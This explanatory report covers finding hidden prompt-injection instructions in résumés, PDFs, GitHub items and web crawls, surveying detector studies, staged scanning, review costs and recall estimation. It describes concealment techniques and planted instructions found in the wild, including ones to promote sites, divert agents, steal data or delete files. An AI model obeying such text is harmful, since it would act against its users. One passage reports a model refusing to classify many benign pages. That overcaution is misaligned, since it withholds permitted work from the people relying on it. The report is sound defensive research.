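Evidence on whether these prompts work is mixed. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added one of the arXiv prompts to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple prompts could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time. The ICML organisers found that their instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most of the models they tried. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of only 1.6% for web pages, perhaps because the ICML instruction asked for a phrase to be included, which does not conflict with writing a review.

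### Concealed text in 196,682 résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. One set of 83,277 covers July 2024 to November 2025, and another of 113,405 goes back to July 2019. The team built two detectors, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.

The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, applies four rules to each piece of text in a PDF. They look for type smaller than about 4 points, text colour too close to the background, a rendered area that is almost uniform, and text that leaves hardly any ink on the page. About 2% of résumés trigger at least one rule. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting.

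The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives GPT-5 the extracted text and images of all the pages. It prompts the model to identify which parts of the text are missing from the images and whether someone seems to have hidden them on purpose.

Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés in the newer set, and the team checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed |
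|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Weighting these results by the size of each group gives a precision of 86.1% for the cascade and 92.7% for the vision detector. The cascade's false alarms included decorative text and watermark fragments. The vision detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

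The precision is high partly because concealed text is common in résumés. The counts imply that the cascade wrongly flagged about 110 of some 61,300 clean résumés, a false-positive rate of 0.18%, and that the vision detector's rate was 0.07%. On the web, where there are 8 true cases per million, the same rates would give both a precision below 1%.

The comparison left out a quarter of the newer résumés, mainly because the vision detector timed out on very long files. The check for missed cases also covered only 100 résumés. It found none, but the miss rate could still be about 3%, which would mean some 1,800 missed résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors found.

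Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on the extracted text of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden content. PromptArmor, which asks a language model for a verdict, found 7 of the 100, and Meta's Prompt Guard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly everything, and its precision of 0.9% was slightly worse than picking résumés at random. Both of the team's own detectors had flagged all 100 positive cases and passed all 9,900 clean ones. The test therefore shows how the general detectors handle clear cases, but not how much better the team's detectors are.

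In the full scan, the cascade flagged 993 résumés in the newer set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the older one (0.91%), or about 1% overall. This count includes false alarms, and applying the measured precision reduces it to about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound, which is correct only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

Most of the flagged résumés contained no explicit instruction (90.5% in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one). Most of the hidden text listed skills, and some of it was job requirements copied from an advertisement, invented experience or extra qualifications. The practice is older than AI screening. The rate of hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, presumably because applicants hoped to fool keyword-matching software. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

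Even a perfect search for instruction-like wording would miss nine in ten of these résumés. A hidden list of programming tools is the same text as a visible one, so changing the threshold or improving the training would not help. This probably also explains most of the low recall of PromptArmor and Prompt Guard. If about ten of the 100 positive cases contained an instruction, a perfect instruction detector would have found only about ten.

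Based on the reported shares, about 139 résumés, or 0.07%, contain an instruction under the functional rule, which excludes hidden keywords. That is still nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. To find the other 1,900 résumés as well, a recruiter has to compare what a person sees with what a machine reads.

False information raises the same problem. Li built five kinds of Office document that mislead a model without giving it any instruction. One contains a hidden, false statement that a company holds a security certificate. Another is a spreadsheet with no hidden text, in which a cell displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000, the number most extraction programs return. The documents misled the system in 64% of 400 trials with eight chat assistants and coding agents. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDFs whose extracted text also differs from the page, even though nobody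 has added a hidden message.

### A controlled test on generated PDFs

Résumé reviewers cannot be certain whether an applicant meant to hide something. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *CrackedPDFs* by making the files themselves. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and turned them into 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contained hidden instructions. They paired injected files with harmless ones made from the same documents, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising traces of the generator.

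Their main detector combines the extracted words with the drawing commands inside the PDF, which set the text's position, size, font and colour. It does not render the page. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of 973 injected PDFs and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 others, or 4%. Nearly all of the false alarms must have been on the matched harmless files, because the detector's 95.9% accuracy on the 973 pairs alone implies about 80 errors, the same number as on the whole test set. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 8% on the matched files and close to zero on the original documents.

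Neither the extracted text nor the drawing commands worked well alone. Prompt Guard, which read only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injected files. A logistic regression that used only the drawing commands had an F1 of 0.502, barely above the 0.5 that flagging every file would have scored. A more flexible model with the same information reached 0.651. A word-weight model got a perfect score, but it relied partly on marker words that the generator had placed around each instruction. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed these markers from their main detector's input and do not treat the perfect score as a real result.

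The benchmark supports combining the two kinds of evidence, at least for synthetic one-page PDFs whose hiding methods resemble those in the training data. The detector did much worse on some methods that were left out of training. When instructions were spelled out as acrostics, it scored the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Innocent hidden text

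Most hidden text has nothing to do with AI. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. After they removed the routine markers that known bots leave, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text. Of these, 2,281 were aimed at AI systems, and 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent. Most of the rest were notes to human editors, disabled text and markers for other software. A reviewer who opened items with hidden text at random would read about 2,150 for each one aimed at an AI system and about 114,000 for each attack.

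An item with hidden text is still more likely than the average item to contain instructions aimed at AI systems. The census found hidden text aimed at AI systems in 16 of every million items overall and in 465 of every million items with hidden text, which is 29 times as many. The factor would be lower if the census had also counted visible instructions. A factor of 29 usefully adds to the evidence from wording, but a single test of web pages would need a factor of 125,000.

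On GitHub, a searcher can also easily blame the wrong person for hidden text. Projects often put guidance in hidden comments in their templates, and GitHub copies the template into each new issue or pull request. Of the 13,141 items that two rounds of language-model checks had kept, 60% contained only template text. If Nakibly and Babo had not compared the items with the templates, they would have attributed that text to the people who opened the issues and pull requests.

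Other formats also have harmless hidden content. Li found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 ordinary Word files, hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. Web pages have collapsed menus and image descriptions for blind readers. Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in 1,777 GitHub README files and found that nearly all were part of emoji or of Persian or Arabic spelling, or came from copying errors, though one file contained an instruction to AI agents.

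Scanned documents often have an invisible layer of searchable text over the picture of each page. A rule against invisible text would flag every such page. Comparing this layer with text read from the rendered page should clear most of them, because the picture shows the same words.

### Visible instructions, missing pages and cost

Comparing the two views cannot catch an instruction that a person can also see. Few of the known cases on the web use visible instructions, but an attacker who expects no person to read a page has no reason to hide anything on it. A person may also overlook a sentence in the body of a long email, even if it isn't hidden.

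Headers, comments and metadata have no visible version to compare against. In these fields, only the wording and the apparent audience can distinguish an attack from a harmless note, so the searcher has to rely on the text detectors, which raise false alarms.

The comparison also needs the original file. A document store that keeps only extracted text loses the colours, sizes and positions. An archive of web pages without their style sheets and scripts may not show what a visitor saw.

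Rendering is also slow. The table shows the reported time per item and how long one machine would take to process the firm's two million documents one at a time. The studies used different hardware and documents, so only the large differences matter.

| Method | Time per item | Two million items |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting hidden comments from GitHub text (Nakibly and Babo) | 0.2 milliseconds | 8 minutes |
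| Reading the display settings in Office files (Li) | 0.5 milliseconds | 17 minutes |
| Visual rules, then GPT-5 on excerpts (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.35 seconds | 1 month |
| Rendering Office files with two programs (Li) | 12 seconds | 9 months |
| GPT-5 on page images and full text (Zhang and colleagues) | 25 seconds | 19 months |
| PhantomLint on research papers (Murray) | 68 seconds | 4 years |

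A firm could divide the work among many machines but would pay the same fees for GPT-5. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, two million résumés would cost about $200 with the cascade and $27,000 with the vision detector.

The fast methods work because many formats record whether text is visible. Li's tool, Prism, follows the published rules for Office files to work out which text a person would see and how each number would appear. It needs to render a file only when the layout is in doubt, which would apply to about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word files but almost every presentation. It raised five flags on 193 harmless files (2.6%), some for real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide.

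Web pages are harder to check this way, because style sheets and scripts can change what appears. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes a method that loads each page in a browser and tests every piece of text for size, contrast, position and clipping. This avoids OCR but still requires rendering the page.

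## Combining detectors in stages and reviewing what they flag

No test described so far both uses little enough compute to run on a billion pages and is accurate enough for people to read everything it flags. Searchers therefore scan in stages. A string match or small classifier checks every document, a stronger model examines the documents it flags, and people read what the stronger model flags. The idea is older than language models. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a paper on choosing among injection detectors, cites a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones, whose face detector used quick tests to discard most of an image before examining the rest.

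Most of the saving comes from running the expensive model on only a small share of the pages. In *BrowseSafe++*, frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages. At those prices, a billion pages would cost $19 million to $181 million, while 100,000 pages would cost $1,900 to $18,000. The benchmark's own small detector costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages, or $180,000 for the billion.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for catching jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the two together use roughly 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The designers set the first threshold loosely, to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and the second strictly, to flag only 0.1% of ordinary chats.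 A web scan needs a much stricter first stage, because passing on 10% of a billion pages would leave 100 million for the second stage.

### Google's scan of Common Crawl

Google ran a three-stage scan on several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers had first tried simple matching, but most matches were harmless quotations in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Adding phrases to the search list tends to bring in more tutorials, because a tutorial may list dozens of variants while an attacker needs only one.

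The first stage was still a string match, with patterns such as "if you are an AI". Gemini, Google's language model, then judged the intent of the text it flagged and whether that text belonged to the document's narrative or seemed out of place. People checked the results.

Besides pranks and helpful notes, the scan found instructions for AI assistants to promote a site's business over others, including one long prompt that an automated marketing tool seemed to have generated. Other sites used injections to keep agents away, and one of these tried to send them to a page that streams endless text. A few injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows was a site owner's experiment. Several contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers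 had published in 2025.

Google does not publish the number of malicious cases behind the 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would be 32%, and chance would produce a rise at least that large about 18% of the time if nothing had changed. A rise from 250 to 330 would almost certainly be real, provided the cases were independent. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition. An edition of 3 billion pages is 32% larger than one of 2.27 billion, so the difference in size could account for the whole rise.

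Google also didn't report how many pages entered and left each stage, so nobody outside the company can work out the base rate or the precision of any stage. Andrews did report the number of responses searched and the number of sites with injection attempts.

### A billion pages in two stages

As a hypothetical example of what such a scan might achieve, suppose a billion pages include 8,000 with a hidden instruction. Stage one keeps 100,000 pages and has 60% recall. Stage two has 95% recall and flags 2% of the clean pages it receives.

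| | True cases | Clean pages | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 8,000 | 999,992,000 | 0.0008% |
| Kept by stage one | 4,800 | 95,200 | 4.8% |
| Flagged by stage two | 4,560 | 1,904 | 70.5% |

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each page can read the 6,464 flagged pages in 54 hours. For half the flags to be true, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate must be 125,000. The ratio is about 6,300 for stage one and 47.5 for stage two, so neither stage could reach that level alone. Together they have a ratio of about 299,000, the product of the two.

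Recall also multiplies across stages, so the overall recall is 57% (0.60 × 0.95). Stage one missed 3,200 of the 3,440 missed cases. Even a perfect second stage would find only 240 more, because it never receives the pages that stage one dropped.

Stage one in this example is not especially strict. It keeps about 95 clean pages per million, ten times as many as the phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues.

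### Why the surviving pages are harder

The 2% false-positive rate makes this design look better than it is. Stage two receives only pages that stage one flagged for resembling attacks, so nearly all the clean ones are hard negatives. A rate measured on random pages would not show how often stage two wrongly flags them.

*BrowseSafe++* gives an idea of how common false alarms are. It started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that either a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had flagged. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates. Three large models voted twice on each, and *BrowseSafe++* kept only the 5.3% that got at least four of the six votes. The votes could be wrong, but by the models' judgement about 19 in 20 candidates were clean.

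The benchmark also allows a more realistic estimate for stage two. It has equal numbers of injected and clean pages, so a model's recall follows from its accuracy and false-positive rate. The next table applies two current models' results on HTML pages to the 100,000 items left after stage one. The last row uses a 30% false-positive rate, close to that of Shire and Kim's detector on harmless prompts about security.

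| Stage two | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 95% | 2% | 4,560 | 1,904 | 71% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 3,844 | 3,837 | 50% | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 4,633 | 13,633 | 25% | 152 |
| Many hard negatives | 95% | 30% | 4,560 | 28,560 | 14% | 276 |

Even the figures in the middle rows may be optimistic. The benchmark's clean pages are copies of attacked pages without the injection, so they contain ordinary instructions such as button labels, but few were chosen because they quote attacks. At least one detector, Prompt Guard 2, flagged real security documents far more often than ordinary prose.

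Selecting text with a string match slightly helps recall on the text that passes, because the true cases in it contain explicit wording. For example, converting the benchmark's pages to Markdown lowered recall by only 4 points on attacks that told the model to ignore earlier instructions, far less than on some other kinds of attack.

Stage two adds most when it uses evidence that stage one did not. A classifier that reacts to the word "ignore" will flag many of the same tutorials as a search for that word. It is better to check whether the text belongs in the document, as Google did, or whether a person could see it. Zhang and colleagues' résumé detector applies the same principle in reverse order, checking the text's appearance first and its meaning second.

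An operator can measure stage two's false-positive rate on the texts that stage one passes to it by labelling a random sample of those texts. In a sample of 500, about 476 would be clean. If stage two flags 95 of those, its false-positive rate is probably between 16% and 24%. The labelling takes about four hours. The sample would contain only about 24 texts with hidden instructions, too few for a good estimate of recall.

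### Fitting the flags to the reviewers

Two reviewers have about 80 hours a week between them, enough to read 9,600 pages at 30 seconds each. If stage two flags 18,000 pages, the operator can sort them by score and have the reviewers start with the highest. The threshold is then the score of the 9,600th page. This is better than choosing a round number such as 0.5, which may give the reviewers far too few pages or far too many.

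If stage two splits documents into pieces, a single threshold would fill the reviewers' list with long documents, because each piece is another chance for a false positive. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* sets the threshold from the false-positive rate wanted for a whole document, so longer documents get a stricter threshold. If errors on different pieces are independent, keeping the rate for a document with *N* pieces at α requires a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) for each piece. For a target of 1% and 40 pieces, that is about 0.025%.

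Reviewers' time also limits how far the operator can loosen stage one. Suppose a looser search keeps a million pages and raises recall from 60% to 75%. Under the original assumptions for stage two, the scan finds 5,700 true cases instead of 4,560 but also produces 19,880 false flags. Reading all the flagged pages takes 213 hours instead of 54. Each extra case takes more than eight minutes of reading, compared with 43 seconds per case before. An incident investigator might accept that, though the money for the extra reading may be better spent on a stage two that uses new evidence.

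Some models refuse to classify certain pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 25% to 30% of the pages in *BrowseSafe++*, depending on the format. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% to 8.8% on the pages it answered, but 20% to 24% if refusals counted as flags. Treating refusals as "clean" would be unsafe, and tens of thousands of refused pages would use up human reviewers' time, so it makes more sense to try a different model first.

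Judging near-identical matches as a group, as Khodayari and colleagues did, saves more work than any change of threshold. They grouped their confirmed cases from Common Crawl into 283 templates. Comparing whole pages is much less effective. *BrowseSafe++* removed exact duplicates of pages, which cut its candidates by only 5%. Two pages with the same planted sentence usually differ in their date, their menu or the product they describe, so the software should compare the passage around the match, ignoring case, spacing and numbers.

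A wrong label on a group affects every page in it, sometimes more than a thousand. Grouping pages by the sentence alone can also put a tutorial that quotes an attack in the same group as pages where an attacker planted it. Reviewers can guard against both problems by opening several pages from each large group, preferably from different sites.

### Deferring uncertain documents

An operator can send only the uncertain flags for review, rather than all of them. Software clears documents with low scores, withholds those with high scores and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. This relies on calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of documents with a score of 0.9 contain hidden instructions, as do about 1% of those with a score of 0.01.

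In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested two-stage detection on 47,611 inputs. For the first stage they used Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to give calibrated probabilities, and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. GPT-5.5 reviewed the deferred inputs. No combination cut missed attacks to 1% without deferring more than 91.8% of all inputs, and at that point the systems still flagged 41% to 46% of clean inputs.

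One problem was that the first stage gave attacks it missed very low scores. The larger Prompt Guard missed 93% of the attacks at its default threshold, and the missed ones had an average score of 0.01, so they did not look uncertain. Rescaling the scores made them less extreme but did not change the order of the documents, so the same ones went to the reviewer first. The reviewer's threshold was also badly suited to this job. Lan and colleagues had chosen it to avoid misses, and it flagged 98.6% of clean examples in the data they used to choose it.

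The 91.8% figure does not carry over to an archive, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. Lan and colleagues assigned illustrative penalties of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review, and their three systems averaged between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking every input unread would have averaged 0.12, because only 12% were clean. In an archive with one true case in 100,000 documents, the crude policy with the lowest penalty would instead be to let everything through, at an average of 0.001 per document.

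The overconfidence seems to be general. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three detectors on ordinary prompts, then tested them on other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but in every case they rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be safe. A reviewer who reads only prompts with mid-range scores would see hardly any of the missed attacks.

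A vendor's calibration figure will not show the problem, because the usual measure averages the gap between scores and outcomes over all documents, both attacks and clean text. For Prompt Guard 2 on one kind of indirect attack, Biswas found a low error of 0.06 by this measure, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. He proves that confidently missed attacks can add no more to the overall error than their share of the documents, so confidently missing all 8,000 cases in a billion pages would add at most 0.000008.

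Disagreement between tests is a better reason to defer a document than a middling score. In *BrowseSafe++*, the open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks with its best page format and 88% when a flag in any of three formats counted as a detection. The model therefore detected some attacks in one format that it missed in another. Deferring documents whose verdicts differ would catch these attacks but also produce more false alarms.

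### When the judge reads the attack

A model that judges suspicious text has to read it, so the text may influence the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys research in which the text being judged steered the model judging it. Biswas notes that a judge model follows instructions, a weakness small classifiers don't have.

If a hidden instruction succeeds against the judge in an archive scan, the worst result is one wrong verdict on the document that contains it, provided the judge can do nothing except return a verdict. The judge needs no tools, internet access or memory of earlier documents. Software should accept only a fixed set of answers from it and send anything else to a person. A judge that reads fifty documents in one request could return fifty wrong verdicts, so it is safer to pay for a separate request for each document.

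Asking a model for a verdict also seems to give some protection. Across the fifteen models that *BrowseSafe++* tested as agents, 74% of the injections that a model followed during a task were flagged by the same model when it was asked to classify the page. However, those injections were written for agents, and text written to fool a judge might get past one more often. The operator should therefore keep the documents that the judge clears, along with their stage-one matches, so that a small classifier can check them too and people can read a sample.

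### When to act on a flag

An organisation has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged document is a true case. Acting on a clean document has a cost *A*, the cost of a false alarm, and leaving a true case alone has a cost *M*, the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*A*, and that of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

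*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for cases where correct decisions cost nothing. The costs below are invented.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold an ordinary page from agents | $1 | $99 | 1% |
| Withhold a security article from a security team's agent | $20 | $99 | 17% |
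| Delete the only copy of a document already withheld from agents | $500 | $5 | 99% |

The cost of a miss is low in the last row because withholding has already removed most of the danger, so deletion prevents only what is left. Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points, as we would if we counted the full $99 again here. He also notes that costs can differ from case to case, as with credit card payments of different sizes, so one threshold need not apply to every document.

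Given these figures, an operator could withhold all 100,000 stage-one survivors from agents on the first day, because 4.8% of them are true cases, and release documents as later stages clear them. That would temporarily hide one page in 10,000. The estimated precision of stage two is 14% to 71%, well below the 99% needed for deletion, so a person should read a document before anyone deletes it.

The third choice, besides leaving the document alone or withholding it, is to send it to a reviewer. If we use Lan and colleagues' costs and assume the reviewer makes no mistakes, review has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.5% and 50%. Leaving the document alone is better below 0.5%, and withholding it is better above 50%.

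The detector's score can't be used directly as *p* in the rule, because it reflects the share of attacks in the training data. A detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and clean texts may give a page a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Elkan's formula corrects for a different base rate, in effect by multiplying these odds by the odds that a document in the new collection is an attack. If one document in 100,000 is an attack, the corrected probability is only 0.1%, too low even to justify withholding the page. Among the stage-one survivors it would be 83%. But the formula assumes that the clean documents are of the same kind as in training, and those among the survivors are not. It is safer to have reviewers read a hundred pages with similar scores and use the share that turn out to be attacks as *p*.

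### Annotating, withholding or deleting

The mildest response to a confirmed hit is to leave the document in place and annotate it with the instruction's location, requested action and apparent author. This suits pranks and helpful notes, but it is weak protection against a serious attack, because an agent that receives the text with a warning label may still follow the instruction.

Withholding keeps the text from agents while people can still read it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a filter for live agents that uses Prompt Guard 2 to check everything a tool returns and replaces any flagged response in full with a notice that the data was omitted. In a stored collection, the operator can often remove just the planted passage from the agent's copy. A job posting with one hostile line is still useful without it, and so is an email thread with an attack in one message.

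Deleting flagged documents is hard to justify for most collections, because it destroys evidence that investigators may need and examples that would help the next scan. Companies may also have to keep the documents for legal reasons.

If stage two wrongly flags 20% of the clean pages that matched the search, deleting every flagged page without review would remove about 19,000 clean pages. That is only 0.002% of the web collection, but many of the clean pages that matched explain how the attacks work, so a security team's agent would lose some of the material it most needs. The operator can reduce this loss by keeping a list of known security publishers and having a person review their flagged pages, but should not exempt those publishers altogether, since anyone can post a comment on a security blog.

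### Finding out which agents read it

An agent's logs may show whether it has read a stored document, which the document itself does not show. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants list the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer a request, with the user and the time. A field for each resource shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in it. An investigator should search by the document's identifier rather than by this field, because the attacks that matter most are the ones the software failed to detect.

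Microsoft (2026) has also published a playbook for such investigations. It first covers who used the AI system and when, then what the system accessed, and finally any alerts. After a retrospective scan, the investigator already has the document, so they can start at the second step by finding every session that opened it. They can then check what the agent did next, such as sending an email or changing a file. According to TechInformed, the playbook depends on licences for several Microsoft security products, so not every organisation can follow it as written.

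An agent may have read the document even if the search finds no record of it. The Copilot records identify each prompt and response but do not include their text. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft keeps the records for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on paid logging. One of these applications could have read a planted document in March, and the record would be gone by the time a scan found the document in December.

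## Estimating what the scan missed

Operators can measure a scan's precision by reading the pages it flagged, but they can't measure its recall this way, because the cases it missed are among the unflagged pages, which nobody has a reason to read. The two-stage web scan in the previous section finds 4,560 pages with hidden instructions and misses 3,440 others among nearly a billion clean ones, but its operator would know only the first number. Researchers who scan the web usually call their counts lower bounds, which is accurate but doesn't show whether they found most of the cases or one in a hundred.

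Reading random pages from the whole collection hardly helps. At 8 true cases per million, a sample of 100,000 pages contains 0.8 true cases on average, and 45% of such samples contain none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the necessary sample size depends on rarity. For a random sample of *n* pages, the variance of the estimated recall is about

R(1 − R) / (nπ)

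where R is the true recall and π is the base rate. Since nπ is the expected number of true cases in the sample, the clean pages add nothing to the estimate. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, correct a common mistake about this. Lawyers often say that a sample of 385 documents gives recall to within 5 percentage points, but that takes 385 relevant documents. A web sample with 385 true cases would need about 48 million pages, and one person would take more than 200 years to read them.

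### Sampling the unflagged pages

In a US lawsuit, each side searches its own files for relevant documents, and software does much of the sorting. To check the result, lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the search rejected. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes a case in which both sides had agreed to this test. The plaintiffs also wanted the defendants to recheck documents they had already marked as relevant. The court refused because reading those documents cannot show whether others are missing.

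The arithmetic is simple if the sample contains some missed cases. In an example by Ahmadia and colleagues, a search of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant, rejects 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the rejected documents and find 10 relevant ones, or 0.67%. Applying that rate to all the rejected documents gives about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it ignores the error in the 10,000 figure, which came from an earlier sample. Relevant documents are 2,500 times as common in this example as hidden instructions are on the web.

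A web sample of that size would almost certainly contain no missed cases, which calls for a different calculation. If a share *m* of the unflagged pages are missed cases, a random sample of *n* pages contains none of them with probability (1 − m)^n. The largest plausible *m*, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

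m ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged pages and find no missed cases, the share of unflagged pages that contain one is probably below 0.1%. In a billion pages, that still allows for a million missed cases, so the scan's recall could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 100%. To show that the scan found at least half the cases, the operator would have to show that it missed no more than the 4,560 it found, or 4.6 per million pages. Reviewers would have to read about 660,000 unflagged pages, which would take three years, without finding a missed case. The attempt would probably fail even though the true recall is 57%, because nine in ten samples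 of that size would contain at least one missed case.

The 3/n limit on false-positive rates given earlier comes from the same rule. Proving that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean document in a million takes about three million clean documents with no false flags. This is much easier than proving a low miss rate, because people need to read only the documents the detector flags.

Courts have also ordered separate samples for each step of a search. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required samples of 500 documents the search had found, 500 that reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that software had excluded from review. An expert reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, and the parties scale up the results to estimate recall.

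This method works badly when true cases are very rare. On the web scan, the equivalent samples would be 500 flagged pages, 500 pages that stage two cleared and 2,000 that stage one dropped. The sample of cleared pages would contain 1.3 missed cases on average, enough for a rough estimate of stage two's misses. The sample of dropped pages would have a less than 1% chance of containing a missed case, so the operator would usually report a recall of about 95%. If that sample did contain one, it would represent half a million missed pages, and the recall estimate would drop below 1%.

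In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to draw small samples, because a small sample is more likely to contain no missed documents, which makes recall look perfect. Estimates from small samples can also be too high on average. In one of his examples, 1,000 of 2,000 flagged documents and 3,000 of 100,000 unflagged ones are relevant, so recall is 25%. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, their average estimate is 31%.

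The usual formula for the interval makes this worse. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, intervals that should have contained the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time. He recommends simulating many pairs of totals for flagged and unflagged relevant documents, each consistent with the samples, then calculating recall for each pair and reporting the range of the middle 95% of results. These intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they averaged 28 percentage points wide in collections where at least 0.3% of documents were relevant.

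Maura Grossman, the special master who signed the chicken order, later took a stricter position in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021). The paper argues that nobody can estimate recall precisely for a single search, and that a sample of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. It accepts recall as a way to compare methods, and the web figures support that use. Methods can also be compared on a single archive. For example, if reviewers confirm 600 of one detector's finds and 500 of another's, the first has 1.2 times the recall of the second, however many cases both missed.

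### Reading more of the high-scoring pages

Missed cases are probably more common just below the threshold than among the lowest-scoring pages. Reviewers can therefore use stratified sampling, in which they divide the unflagged pages into bands by score, read more pages from the higher bands, and scale up the count of missed cases in each band separately. The table shows how reading 3,000 pages might turn out for the web scan. The spread of missed cases across the bands is invented, and a real operator would not know it.

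| Score band | Unflagged pages | Missed cases | Pages read | Likely finds | Estimate of missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | About 1,000 (600 to 1,500) |
| Middle | 10 million | 1,440 | 500 | 0 | Fewer than 60,000 |
| Lowest | 990 million | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | Fewer than 6 million |

The operator learns that the scan missed at least 600 cases, so its recall is at most about 88%. A plain random sample of 3,000 pages would almost never show that. But the operator learns very little about how low recall might be, because nearly all the pages are in the lowest band and reviewers read only 500 pages from that band.

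Importance sampling gives each page its own chance of selection. Each missed case that reviewers find counts as one divided by that chance, so a case with a 1-in-50 chance stands for 50. Marchant and Rubinstein's version updates the chances after each batch of labels to favour the pages where another label would reduce the error most. They tested it on 53,753 pairs of records, of which about one in 1,000 described the same thing. Random sampling, and stratified sampling that favoured no band, had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that concentrated on likely matches. They were estimating F1, however, and even the rarest true cases in their datasets were 37 times as common as hidden instructions on the web.

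Both methods need scores that rank missed cases above ordinary pages. The larger Prompt Guard gave very low scores to the attacks it missed, so sampling by its scores would steer reviewers away from those attacks. A different detector's scores would be a better guide. Low-scoring pages also need some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out any missed cases among them. Including them makes the estimate unstable, though, because one missed case found in the lowest band of the table would count as nearly two million.

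### Planting known instructions

Hidden instructions are rare, so finding the ones a scan missed can mean reading many unflagged pages. An operator can avoid this by planting known instructions in copies of ordinary pages from the archive and running the scan on them. If the scan catches 900 of 1,000, its recall on the planted cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%.

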